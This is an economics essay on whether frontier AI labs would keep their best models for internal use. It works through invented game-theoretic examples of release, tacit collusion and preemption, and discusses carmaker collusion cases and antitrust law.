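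The argument covers two kinds of product. If a lab uses an unreleased model to write an accounting program, customers get the program but never use the model, so the lab withholds it completely. Products like ChatGPT and Claude Code run on the lab's models, so they give customers a controlled version of the model even if the lab closes the API and customers can't connect the model to their own software.

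Big Technology acknowledged that closing the API would probably wipe out the revenue it brings in, just as both companies were preparing to go public. Sam Altman had disavowed the idea that same week, saying, "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing." A month later, SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported that he had again warned about a handful of companies controlling AI. These statements would make a reversal embarrassing, but they don't bind OpenAI, which has good reason to reassure the developers who depend on its API.

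Narayanan and Kapur agree with much of this argument but for different reasons, so their work is a good test of it. They begin from the Bertrand paradox, a result in economics in which two sellers of the same product keep undercutting each other until the price falls to the cost of making one more unit. They think access to frontier models comes unusually close to meeting its conditions, because the models are alike, the labs' costs are similar and customers can switch easily.

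They calculate that if margins fell to 5%, the industry would need $16–32 trillion in annual revenue to recover $4–8 trillion of investment over five years. $32 trillion is about a quarter of the world's GDP. They conclude that labs must move into products, as Big Technology expects.

They argue that products earn lasting profits because customers find it hard to leave, but they don't conclude that labs must keep their models to themselves. A company's documents, working habits and custom software build up around an AI assistant, and moving all of this to another supplier is slow and expensive, even if the competing assistant runs on an equally good model. A lab can therefore profit from products without having an exclusive model, which weakens the argument that a lab selling products should stop selling its model.

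Still, their analysis suggests how a narrow lead could be profitable. A lab could use a few months of exclusive capability to win customers, who would stay after competitors caught up because leaving is difficult. But the lab would have to build and sell the product within those months, and large companies rarely change important software that quickly.

Competition from established software companies gives a lab another reason to keep its model. Narayanan and Kapur note that Microsoft and Google can add AI to software that businesses already use. A lab that sells API access to a software company supplies a competitor that has better access to customers. If the model is the lab's only advantage, the lab may not want to share it. This seems to be the best argument for Big Technology's prediction, though it would justify refusing to supply particular competitors rather than the whole market.

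Closing an API would also cost some labs more than others. ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue, whereas Anthropic still earned most of its revenue through its API in early 2026. This suggests OpenAI had less to lose by closing its API, a step Altman disavowed. Claude Code was growing fast enough that Anthropic might soon depend less on its API too. Nathan Lambert, whose prediction Narayanan and Kapur call sharper than their own, expects frontier labs to let their API businesses decline to protect more profitable products.

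### A worked example

Suppose that Alder, the invented lab from earlier, has one million chips and can't get more this quarter. It uses 600,000 of them for research and must decide what to do with the other 400,000 now that it has just finished its best model. All the figures here are invented.

If Alder sells the new model widely, it uses all 400,000 chips to serve customers and makes a profit of $4 billion. Profit here means what customers pay minus the extra cost of serving them, excluding the chips, which Alder pays for either way. It could instead charge more and serve only the customers who value the model most. That would use 200,000 chips and make $3 billion, leaving the other 200,000 chips free for research.

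Alder could also keep the new model to itself and go on selling last year's, which would use 200,000 chips and earn $1.2 billion. Or it could sell nothing and use all 400,000 chips for research. The table adds the value of the extra research to the profit from customers, using three possible values for a quarter of research on one chip. It leaves out any value Alder gets from being the model's only user.

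| Plan | Profit from customers | Total if a research chip is worth $3,000 | Total at $10,000 | Total at $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the new model widely | $4.0bn | **$4.0bn** | $4.0bn | $4.0bn |
| Sell it to fewer customers at a high price | $3.0bn | $3.6bn | **$5.0bn** | $7.0bn |
| Keep it and sell the older model | $1.2bn | $1.8bn | $3.2bn | $5.2bn |
| Keep it and sell nothing | $0 | $1.2bn | $4.0bn | **$8.0bn** |

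Moving 200,000 chips from customers to research would cost Alder $1 billion of profit, or $5,000 a chip, so it should move them once each chip is worth more than that for research. But it should still sell the new model to the customers who will pay the most for it, because keeping that model and selling the older one would free the same number of chips and earn $1.8 billion less.

If only the value of chips counts, a lab gains more by keeping its model when each chip is worth more than $15,000 in research, because the 200,000 chips still serving the best customers earn $3 billion, or $15,000 each. A lab short of chips therefore has reason to raise prices well before it has reason to withhold a model. Anthropic's terms for Mythos Preview partly resembled the high-price plan, since the company charged selected partners two and a half times what it later charged the public for Fable 5.

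Exclusive use lowers this threshold. Suppose a research chip is worth $10,000. Alder's best way to keep the model is then to sell nothing, which is worth $4 billion, while selling at a high price is worth $5 billion. Alder should keep the model if being its only user is worth more than the $1 billion difference, whether from better products, less distillation or slower competitors. If a chip is worth $3,000, exclusivity must be worth more than $2.2 billion.

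The value of exclusivity is the hardest of these to estimate, and it shrinks as competitors catch up. The value of research is also uncertain. The example treats every research chip as equally useful, though later ones would probably add less. But if research gains compound, one quarter's work could be worth far more than it seems at the time. Anthropic appears to be counting on something like this. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if this fails.

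A need for cash favors selling the model, because customers pay now and research may pay later or never. If Alder is short of money and counts each dollar from customers as worth $1.50, the point at which chips alone justify keeping the model rises from $15,000 to $22,500. Lower prices favor keeping it. If a crowded market halved Alder's profit from customers while its research stayed just as valuable, that point would fall from $15,000 to $7,500.

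## Does competition force release when every rival can also hold back?

People who expect competition to prevent hoarding often rely, knowingly or not, on an argument Joseph Bertrand made in 1883. He argued that sellers of the same product would undercut each other until the price fell to cost. Economists call this process Bertrand competition and its result the Bertrand paradox.

The result requires identical products, equal costs, and customers who know both prices and switch easily. It also requires each seller to have enough capacity to serve the whole market, which frontier labs often lack. A lab whose chips are already fully used gains nothing from a price cut, because it can't serve the customers it would attract.

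Bertrand also assumed that the product is for sale and is worth only what customers will pay for it. But an AI lab can benefit from a model it doesn't sell by using it internally.

### A game between two labs

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented labs, finish equally good new models in the same month. Each must decide whether to release its model or keep it, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are also invented and represent profit over the months when the model is new.

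If neither lab releases, each earns 5 from selling its older model and gains *k*, the value of using its new model internally. A lab that releases alone earns 12 but loses 1 because competitors learn from its model's outputs. The other lab can no longer sell its older model, so it gets only *k*. If both release, price competition reduces each lab's earnings to 4, and each again loses 1. A lab that releases gets none of *k*, because serving customers uses up the chips it needs for internal work.

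| | Birch releases | Birch keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder releases** | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 11, Birch *k* |
| **Alder keeps** | Alder *k*, Birch 11 | Alder 5 + *k*, Birch 5 + *k* |

If Birch releases, Alder gets 3 by releasing and *k* by keeping, so it should release when *k* is below 3. If Birch keeps its model, Alder gets 11 by releasing and 5 + *k* by keeping, so it should release when *k* is below 6. Birch faces the same choice.

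When *k* is below 3, each lab releases, whatever it expects the other to do. If *k* is 2, each lab gets 3, although each would have got 7 if both had kept their models. In this range competition forces release, as its defenders hope, at least if the labs play only once.

When *k* is between 3 and 6, one lab releases its model and the other holds back. Suppose *k* is 4, Alder releases and Birch doesn't. Alder gets 11 and would get 9 by holding back, while Birch gets 4 and would get 3 by releasing, so neither wants to switch. The reverse arrangement is just as stable, and nothing in the game determines which lab releases. If neither can predict the other, then in equilibrium each releases with probability two-thirds, which leaves a one-in-nine chance that neither does.

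When *k* is above 6, both labs keep their models. If *k* is 8 and Birch releases its model, Alder gets 8 by keeping its own and 3 by releasing it. If Birch keeps its model, Alder gets 13 by keeping and 11 by releasing. The labs don't need an agreement or even any knowledge of each other's plans, so a competition regulator would have no collusion to prohibit.

Real labs would value internal use differently, and that makes release more likely. If *k* is 8 for Alder but 2 for Birch, Birch releases and the public can buy the capability. The capability stays off the market only if every lab that has it holds back. Suppose each lab has an independent 70% chance of valuing internal use enough never to release. Two labs would both hold back 49% of the time, but all five of five labs would hold back only 17% of the time. The real chances wouldn't be independent, though, because an advance that makes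 models better at research raises *k* at every lab that has it.

Birch's release makes Alder less willing to release. Alder no longer earns 5 from its older model, so it has less to lose by releasing the new one. But the amount it can earn from the new model falls by more, from 12 to 4.

Weaker price competition could reverse this. If the two models suited different customers and each lab earned 9 when both released, Alder would gain 8 by releasing after Birch but only 6 by releasing first. For *k* between 6 and 8, the labs would either both release their models or both keep them, depending on what each expected the other to do.

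Fiercer competition has the opposite effect. If Bertrand's conditions held exactly, two labs that both released would earn nothing and still lose 1 to leaks, so the second lab would stay out of the market even if it had no internal use for its model. *Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology* (Riordan and Salant, 1994) finds something similar for two firms choosing when to adopt a series of improving technologies. Under Bertrand competition, the same firm makes every adoption, and its efforts to stay ahead use up all its profits. The paper notes that this need not happen in other kinds of market, but it shows that a severe price war can leave customers with one supplier of the best technology instead of two.

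### When a lab can sell a model and still use it

If Alder and Birch have enough chips to serve customers and do all their internal work, a lab that releases also gets *k*. It gets 11 + *k* if it releases alone and 3 + *k* if both release. Whatever the value of *k*, each lab gains 6 by releasing if the other keeps its model and 3 if the other releases, so both release.

Most real cases will be in between. If selling a model loses a lab half the value of using it internally, the thresholds double, so both labs release when *k* is below 6 and both keep when it is above 12. If selling loses a tenth of that value, the thresholds are 30 and 60. A lab can therefore sell a model that is very useful to it internally, as long as selling the model doesn't interfere much with using it. This may be why OpenAI could sell GPT-6.2 Astra even though the model met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

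Leaks could still stop a lab from selling when chips are plentiful, but only if they did much more damage than the game assumes. The game sets a lab's loss from leaks at 1. A lab would refuse to follow its rival's release only if that loss exceeded 4, and would refuse to release first only if it exceeded 7.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) simulates three labs approaching AI that surpasses top human experts. Its central assumption is that chips are scarce, so customers, capability research and safety research all draw on the same supply. Each lab chooses what share goes to capability research, safety gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Labs competing to be first put half their chips into research and finish in 18 months. If all three followed a rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. By Gan's formula, taking that long means putting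 less than 0.1% of chips into capability research, leaving almost 95% for customers.

Competition to be first therefore takes chips away from customers. Gan also finds that adding labs makes each one race harder, as long as the extra labs don't raise the industry's total risk at a given level of research. We can learn little about real labs from the size of the effect, because Gan chose the 50% figure in advance and left income from customers out of the labs' payoffs. But labs would plausibly serve fewer customers if they cared more about winning the research race.

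Adding a research race to the original game, where chips are scarce, can lead one lab to withhold its model because the other does. Suppose a lab that releases its model while its rival withholds one falls behind in research, which reduces its payoff by 4, from 11 to 7. If *k* is 2.5 and Birch releases, Alder should release too, because it gets 3 by releasing and 2.5 by withholding. But if Birch withholds, Alder should also withhold, because it gets 7.5 by withholding and 7 by releasing. Each lab does best by copying the other, so the market could settle with both releasing or both withholding.

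### The race to be first

So far, we have assumed that the labs decide at the same time whether to release. In practice a lab can wait, which gives it time to improve the model or its safeguards, but its rival may release first. Economists call it preemption when a firm acts early to get ahead of a rival.

Suppose that two labs, Alder and Birch, are each deciding when to release a model. The first to release earns 10, minus a launch cost that starts at 12 and falls by 1 each month as the safeguards improve. The second earns 4, no matter when the first launches. A lab with no rivals would wait until month 12, when launching costs nothing, and earn the full 10. But if Birch plans to launch in month 12, Alder does better to launch in month 11 and earn 9 than to come second and earn 4. Birch would then prefer month 10, and so on back to month 6, when the first lab earns 4, the same as the second.

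*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) proved that when two firms are deciding when to adopt a new technology, the threat of preemption makes being first worth no more than being second. The paper also showed that this result doesn't extend to markets with more than two firms, so the finding may not apply to five or six frontier labs.

Fudenberg and Tirole found that even with two firms, if being first brings only a small gain, both may wait and adopt together at the later date that suits them best. Suppose a lab that released alone in month 11 would earn only 6 before launch costs and 5 after them, while a joint release in month 12 would earn each lab 5.5. Neither lab would gain by going early. Frontier labs may be close to this case if rivals can match any release within weeks.

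Adopting a technology is also different from releasing it. A factory that installs a better machine benefits without selling the machine to anyone. For a lab, adopting a new model means using it internally, and the threat of preemption gives the lab a reason to do so as early as possible. That threat gives it a reason to sell early only if the reward goes to the first seller, perhaps because customers tend to stay with their first supplier.

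A scientist's decision about when to publish is a closer comparison. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) analyzes researchers who make breakthroughs in private and decide how long to develop them. Waiting improves the work but risks letting a rival publish first and take the credit. When researchers differ in ability, the more efficient one always lets ideas mature longer. If labs behave similarly, the most capable lab may hold its finished models the longest, even if it has no plan to hoard them.

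There is good evidence that the fear of being scooped makes scientists hurry. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used a public database of protein structures, each scored for quality, and estimated how important each structure had looked before work on it began. Scientists finished structures at the 90th percentile of importance over two months faster than those at the 10th, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The pattern was weaker among government-funded groups that cared less about publishing first, which suggests that competition was responsible, and not just that the more promising structures were harder to solve.

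A biologist gets no credit for an unpublished structure, though, while a lab can profit from a model it never sells. The pressure that Hill and Stein measured would affect a lab only to the extent that its rewards depend on release.

Secrecy further weakens the pressure to release. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models patent races in which firms keep improving their innovations before filing. If firms can see each other's progress, each files early for fear that its rival is about to file, which makes the rival file even earlier. If progress is secret, neither knows how close the other is, and they file later on average. They still become less patient over time, since a rival that hasn't filed yet may be about to. Frontier labs can't inspect one another's internal models, so we should expect them to release later than they would if those models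 were visible.

The same secrecy may encourage labs to develop models faster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that profit from being more capable than each other but share the risk of a disaster if their capabilities get ahead of safety research. Mutual restraint is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The analysis fixes the delay before deployment, so it doesn't show whether firms would choose to lengthen that delay.

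If a lab is holding back a model for safety reasons, a rival's release can give it a reason to release too. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a lab whose new system would help both the people who fix software and the people who attack it. Defenders get no head start if the lab sells the system to everyone at once or withholds it from everyone. The lab does best by giving defenders early access for a period that balances the benefit to them against the cost of delaying general sale. The paper's estimates of AI systems' abilities come from asking a panel of language models, so the trade-off is more convincing than any exact number of weeks for early access.

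This analysis assumes the lab has no competitors. If another lab sold attackers an equally good model halfway through the period, the defenders' head start would end, and so would the reason for waiting. GPT-5.5 put Anthropic in roughly this position in April 2026, although OpenAI's guardrails meant attackers didn't automatically get everything the model could do.

### What the leaders already sell

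A company that already has a successful product gains less from a better one than a newcomer would, because some of the new sales replace old ones. If a monopolist earns 5 from its current product and could earn 12 from a new one, it gains only 7, while a newcomer would gain the full 12. This is the replacement effect, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Arrow was writing about whether a company would invest in an invention, but the same calculation applies when a lab decides whether to release a finished model.

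The replacement effect accounts for much of the two labs' reluctance to go first. Alder loses the 5 from its older model if it releases alone, so it will release alone only if *k* is below 6. A lab with no older model would lose only *k*, so it would release alone whenever *k* was below 11. A newcomer with a frontier model should therefore be more eager to sell it than an established lab with the same model.

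Arrow's comparison was about inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the ranking can reverse for new products, because a monopolist that sells both the old and new products can set both prices, whereas a newcomer has to compete with whoever sells the old one. In one version of the analysis, the monopolist has more to gain than the newcomer if and only if the new product is better than the old one. New frontier models are usually better than the ones they replace, so an established lab may be more willing to release than Arrow's argument implies. But no leading lab is a monopolist, and each would still face competition from the others' older models.

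The replacement effect was strong in at least one fast-moving industry. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2013) examined makers of hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998. Established firms innovated later than newcomers, despite having much lower costs and strong reasons to innovate first. Their reluctance to take sales from their own products explained at least 51% of the gap. The effect is probably weaker in AI, because a model that competitors will overtake within months isn't worth protecting for long.

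An established lab might also hold a finished model in reserve to deter newcomers. In an online discussion of Anthropic's plans, one commenter imagined a market in which two labs sell the best models and everyone else has given up. A newcomer could spend $10 billion to catch up, but the leaders would respond by cutting prices or releasing the next model they had held back. The commenter thought Intel and the gene-sequencing company Illumina had discouraged competitors this way, earning large margins while keeping improvements ready.

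Suppose a newcomer would have to spend 10 to match the leaders' current models and would then earn 15. If a leader could respond by releasing a better model that would cut those earnings to 2, the newcomer would lose 8 and should stay out. The leader could then keep selling its older model at a comfortable price without ever releasing the better one. It would be withholding the better model for commercial reasons, but this would be hoarding only if the lab also wanted exclusive use of the model.

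A reserve deters newcomers only if they believe it exists. Mills gathered accounts of internal models far stronger than the ones on sale, and these accounts could discourage a potential competitor even if nobody at the labs intended them to. The leaders would also have to resist using their reserves against each other, a temptation that a single leader wouldn't face. If *k* is close to zero, Alder gets 11 by releasing its reserve and only about 5 by holding it, so it has a strong incentive to release and take Birch's customers.

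Newcomers may also overtake the leaders. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can sometimes persuade rivals to give up, depending on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. The top labs do leapfrog each other. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, arguably overtook GPT-5 a few months after GPT-5 launched. A model held in reserve for a year might therefore no longer deter rivals.

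In a related debate about patents in the early 1980s, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery suggested that a monopolist might outspend more efficient competitors to win a patent and keep them out. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, replied that this assumes nobody can transfer the patent afterwards. If companies can trade patents, the more efficient newcomer wins the race. Keeping a model secret gives a lab weaker protection than a patent would, because it doesn't stop anyone else from training an equally good model.

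### Rivals outside the leading group

Companies outside the leading group can influence the labs without matching their best models. A customer who can run a good open-weight model cheaply will pay a lab only for how much better its model is, which limits the lab's price. The table shows how this could change the original game, again with invented figures. Earnings for labs that release already subtract the loss of 1 from leaks.

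| Best outside model | Each lab's older model earns, if neither releases | A lone releaser gets | Each gets if both release | Both release if *k* is | Both keep if *k* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well behind the labs' older models | 5 | 11 | 3 | below 3 | above 6 |
| As good as the older models | 1 | 9 | 3 | below 3 | above 8 |
| Almost as good as the new models | 0 | 2 | 0 | never | above 2 |

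When outside developers catch up with the labs' older models, those models stop earning much. The labs then have little income to protect by waiting, and at least one lab releases its best model unless *k* is above 8. This is probably the strongest argument for relying on competition, because outside developers push the labs to sell their newest models even if they can match only the older ones.

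If outside models are almost as good as the new ones, neither lab can charge much for its new model, and both keep them to themselves whenever *k* is above 2. The public loses little, since it can get something similar elsewhere. Exclusive use would also be worth less to the labs, so *k* would probably fall.

A lab that expects a new competitor can change its terms instead of withholding its model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a developer that sells a model to a company building an application, knowing that a competitor will arrive later. The developer sets a fee and decides how much technical information to share. Sharing more helps the customer adapt the model, but also makes it easier for the customer to switch to the competitor.

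The developer's best terms depend on how much the customer learns by using this particular model. If the customer learns little, the developer charges a high fee, shares all its information and lets the customer leave when the competitor arrives. If the customer learns more, the developer keeps the fee high but shares less. If the customer learns a great deal, the developer cuts the fee, because a customer with enough experience of the model will stay even though the developer shares more.

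Xu and colleagues don't give their developer the option of keeping the model for itself, but their analysis suggests that a lab that does so may lose later business, because its customers may be gaining experience with a competitor's model in the meantime. The two-lab game leaves this out. If each release in the original game also brought in 2 from later business with customers who stayed, both labs would release when *k* was below 5, rather than below 3, and both would keep their models only when it was above 8.

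## Could labs hold back together without an agreement?

When internal use was worth only 2 to Alder and Birch, each released its model and got 3, although each would have got 7 if both had kept their models. That result depends on the two labs playing only once. Real labs finish new models several times a year and face the same competitors each time, so a lab that releases today has to consider how its rivals will respond. The prospect of retaliation can lead both labs to hold back, even if they never speak to each other.

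### The repeated game

Suppose Alder and Birch each finish an equally good new model every quarter, *k* is always 2, and neither lab has released a model so far. Each expects that if either ever releases, both will release every quarter from then on. This threat is believable because, with *k* at 2, a lab earns more in any single quarter by releasing, whatever the other does.

A lab that keeps withholding gets 7 every quarter. A lab that breaks ranks gets 11 once and 3 in every later quarter, so it gains 4 now and loses 4 each quarter afterwards. Its choice depends on its discount factor, written δ, which is the value today of a dollar of profit that arrives next quarter. Withholding forever is worth 7/(1 − δ), and breaking ranks is worth 11 + 3δ/(1 − δ). Withholding is therefore at least as good if

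δ ≥ (11 − 7)/(11 − 3) = 0.5.

Almost any company is that patient. A lab whose investors want a 23% annual return has a quarterly discount factor of about 0.95.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, derived the same threshold of one-half for two firms that sell identical products and could undercut each other. They stressed that passing the threshold only makes coordination possible. Firms that pass it may still compete in every period as if it were the last, and the theory doesn't predict whether they will coordinate.

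The threshold falls as internal use becomes more valuable. For any *k* below 3, it is (6 − *k*)/8, which is 0.75 when a model has no internal value and approaches 0.375 as *k* approaches 3. When *k* is above 6, each lab keeps its model even without coordination. Advances that make models better at research could therefore first make joint withholding easier to sustain and later make coordination unnecessary.

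Joint withholding also depends on how quickly a lab can respond to the other's release. If Birch needs two quarters to bring out its own model, Alder gets 11 twice before its income falls to 3, and the threshold rises to the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. If Birch needs a year, the threshold is 0.84. If Birch has a finished model in reserve and can release it within days, Alder gains almost nothing by going first. The reserve therefore deters Alder from releasing, though Birch is also tempted to release the model it has ready.

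That deterrent works only if the model held in reserve is ready to sell. GPT-5.5 followed Mythos so quickly that OpenAI must have had it nearly ready, but Anthropic then took almost seven weeks to put Fable 5 on sale. A lab that still has to build safeguards can't retaliate quickly, however good its model is.

### How an outsider breaks the arrangement

Suppose that each quarter, with probability ρ, a developer outside the pair releases an equally good model and permanently ends the arrangement. Alder then has less reason to protect future profits, because it may never receive them. It values those profits as if its discount factor were δ(1 − ρ), which must be at least 0.5 for joint withholding to last. If δ is 0.95, joint withholding breaks down once ρ exceeds about 47%.

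Two labs that respond quickly could hold back together even if they thought an outsider had a 47% chance of catching up each quarter. That amounts to a 92% chance within a year and an expected wait of about six months.

But the tolerance falls steeply as the number of labs grows. In the basic model that Ivaldi and colleagues use, each of *n* firms gets an equal share of the profit from coordinating and could briefly take all of it if it stopped coordinating. The threshold is therefore 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.67 for three firms and 0.8 for five. The table combines their formula with slower responses and the risk of an outsider, again with δ at 0.95.

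| Number of labs | Highest quarterly chance of an outsider that joint withholding survives, if rivals respond in one quarter | If rivals respond in two quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 47% | 26% |
| Three | 30% | 14% |
| Five | 16% | 6% |

Five labs that need six months to respond couldn't hold back together if an outsider had much more than a one-in-five chance of catching up within a year.

An outsider can also break the arrangement by matching only the labs' older models, which then earn each lab 1 instead of 5. With *k* at 2, joint withholding is then worth 3 a quarter to each lab, the same as if both released, so neither gains from withholding, however patient it is. Followers can match last year's models much more easily than this year's, so this may be the more important way that open-weight developers prevent coordination.

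### Do frontier labs meet the conditions?

There are few frontier labs, but by the wider counts there may still be too many to hold back together without an agreement. The economists Davies and Olczak note that prosecuted cartels have six members on average, often of very different sizes, whereas research on tacit collusion finds it among fewer, more similar firms. Cartel members can meet to settle their differences, and six unequal labs would find it much harder to reach the same result without communicating.

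Labs do easily meet the condition that rivals can see when one of them stops holding back. In many industries, a firm can secretly cut its price for a favoured customer, and its competitors notice only that their sales have fallen. Ivaldi and colleagues show that such firms may have to start a price war after every bad month, because they can't tell weak demand from cheating. A lab can't secretly put a model on general sale, but it could give a few large customers private access, or sell a distilled model that is closer to its best one than anyone realises.

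Labs would find it harder than most firms to know what counts as restraint. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that when products differ, a firm may be unsure whether restraint means only avoiding price cuts or also avoiding quality improvements. Labs have to keep improving what they sell, or followers will overtake them, so they would need a shared idea of how much improvement is acceptable. A rule such as "stay one generation behind your best model" might work if everyone knew what each lab's best model was. But labs keep their unreleased models hidden, so one lab can't tell whether another is holding back or has nothing better to sell.

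To retaliate, a lab needs spare computing power as well as a finished model. But a chip shortage limits how many customers Alder could take as well as how many Birch could win back, so when labs are equally short, it is unclear whether the shortage makes them more or less likely to hold back. A lab with far more chips than its rivals has more to gain from releasing its best model and less to fear from retaliation.

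A better model has the same effect. If Alder's models were good enough to earn it 5 a quarter, instead of 3, when both labs released, its threshold would rise from 0.5 to (11 − 7)/(11 − 5), or 0.67. If Alder would get 7 in open competition, no threat from Birch could persuade it to hold back. The lead changes so often that, at any given time, one of the top labs is likely to think it would do well in open competition.

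Labs also differ in how badly they need money now. Economists call a firm a maverick if it has unusual reasons to compete, such as lower costs or a shorter time horizon. A lab that is running out of cash, or a newcomer with no older model to protect, could be a maverick. A large customer could also tempt an established lab to stop withholding its best model. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, the US government bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion, because rare, large orders make undercutting more profitable and retaliation slower. A government could disrupt joint withholding in the same way by offering one lab a very large contract for its best model.

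Rapid technical change is the best reason to doubt that labs could coordinate. A firm that may soon lose its market to an outsider's or a rival's invention has little reason to hold back now to protect future profits. Ivaldi and colleagues concluded that coordination is unlikely to be a significant concern in markets driven by innovation. They also concluded that collusion on research itself is "very unlikely", because research is uncertain, slow and hard for competitors to observe. These reasons apply to an understanding about which models to develop, but much less to one about when to sell existing models.

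Fast growth partly offsets this. If profits grow by 20% a quarter, the threshold for two labs falls from 0.5 to about 0.42, because each lab has more future income to lose. But growth also attracts new competitors, and the high cost of training a frontier model keeps out only some of them.

Two or three evenly matched labs could plausibly hold back together for a while, especially if they shared investors. In 2026 there are more frontier labs than that, they are less evenly matched, and open-weight developers are close behind them.

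### Two cases from the car industry

Carmakers have twice faced official accusations that they jointly held back technology they already had. Both cases concerned pollution.

In 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* described the main example, a General Motors device that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine. It cost the buyer $5 to $10. The government alleged that the companies could have installed it a year before the 1963 models but agreed to wait. It also alleged that executives falsely claimed that fitting exhaust controls to all 1966 models was technologically impossible. According to the government, the companies installed those controls only because outside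 firms had developed similar devices.

The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and no court decided who was right. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), a grand jury investigated for eighteen months without returning an indictment. The government and the companies, which refused to admit liability, then negotiated for eight months and settled in October 1969 through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial.

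In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded from June 2009 to October 2014 on systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. The companies admitted taking part. A car with a bigger tank can use more fluid and remove more nitrogen oxides. According to the Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), the companies coordinated their tank sizes and the distance a car could travel between refills, and exchanged information about how much fluid their cars would use.

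DieselNet's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for colluding on urea-SCR technology* (2021) quotes the Commission's finding that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen avoided competing to clean exhaust "better than what is required by law", although they had the technology to do it. All three acknowledged their part. BMW and Volkswagen shared the fine, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

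The European decision is good evidence that rivals can prefer to hold back a better product together, but weaker evidence of how much they held back. The Commission treated the collusion as an infringement "by object", so the agreement was illegal whatever its effects. *Uncharted legal territory* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2021) explains that the companies couldn't defend themselves by saying they had never carried out the agreement.

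Neither case shows that companies can hold back together without communicating. The German carmakers met regularly for more than five years, and the American ones had a trade association and an agreement to share patents. If the Germans could have held back without talking, they would have had little reason to take the legal risk of meeting. But court records are a biased sample. Companies that hold back without communicating usually break no law and leave no minutes, so we wouldn't expect to see them in court even if they were common.

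Carmakers also had less to gain from acting alone than an AI lab would. Cleaner exhaust mostly benefits people other than the driver, so a company that offered it early would have won few customers. A better AI model mostly benefits whoever pays for it, so joint withholding should be harder for labs to sustain. The allegation about the 1966 models, if true, also fits the theory about outsiders, because the companies stopped delaying once other firms had their own devices.

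### What competition law allows

US law would probably not prevent Alder and Birch from holding back without discussing it, even though customers would be no better off than if the labs had signed a contract. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, so a violation requires some form of agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* for the principle that tacit coordination alone is not enough. One practical reason for this rule is that a court could hardly order companies in an oligopoly to stop considering how their rivals will respond.

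If competitors actually agree to restrict output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits, an approach called *per se* illegality. Courts judge most other agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which compares the harm to competition with the benefits.

Felstead applies these rules to a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which a lab would pause work on any model that failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs would pause similar work. If each lab decided independently to pause, there would be little legal objection. A contract between labs to pause would carry a considerable risk of *per se* condemnation. If every lab instead signed separately with the same outside auditor, the legal risk would fall between those two cases, because one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. Labs that obeyed a law requiring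 the pause would not be violating competition law.

Most other safety cooperation is legally safer. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold this kind of work. Exchanging planned release dates or prices is much riskier. Labs generally may not coordinate on when to sell a model, and sharing such information can help them coordinate even without a formal agreement.

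Labs would learn more about safety by testing each other's unreleased models than by testing models already on sale. But each would also learn what the other had in reserve, which is the information labs lack when they try to coordinate without an agreement. Felstead notes that access to a competitor's non-public models could let a lab infer commercially sensitive information.

European law may be stricter about such exchanges. Part of the case against the German carmakers was that they had shared information that removed uncertainty about each other's future conduct. In its letter to the companies, the Commission accepted several other kinds of cooperation, including a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank and joint development of dosing software. None of these appeared to make the cleaning systems less effective.

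American labs have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead suggests that Congress could permit agreed pauses if they were temporary, transparent, open to review and tied to specific dangers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Under an exemption, a lab could join a safety pause because it wanted to hoard its models. Felstead's conditions would limit this risk, but someone outside the labs would have to verify that the danger the labs cited was real.

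### Does anything the labs have done look like coordination?

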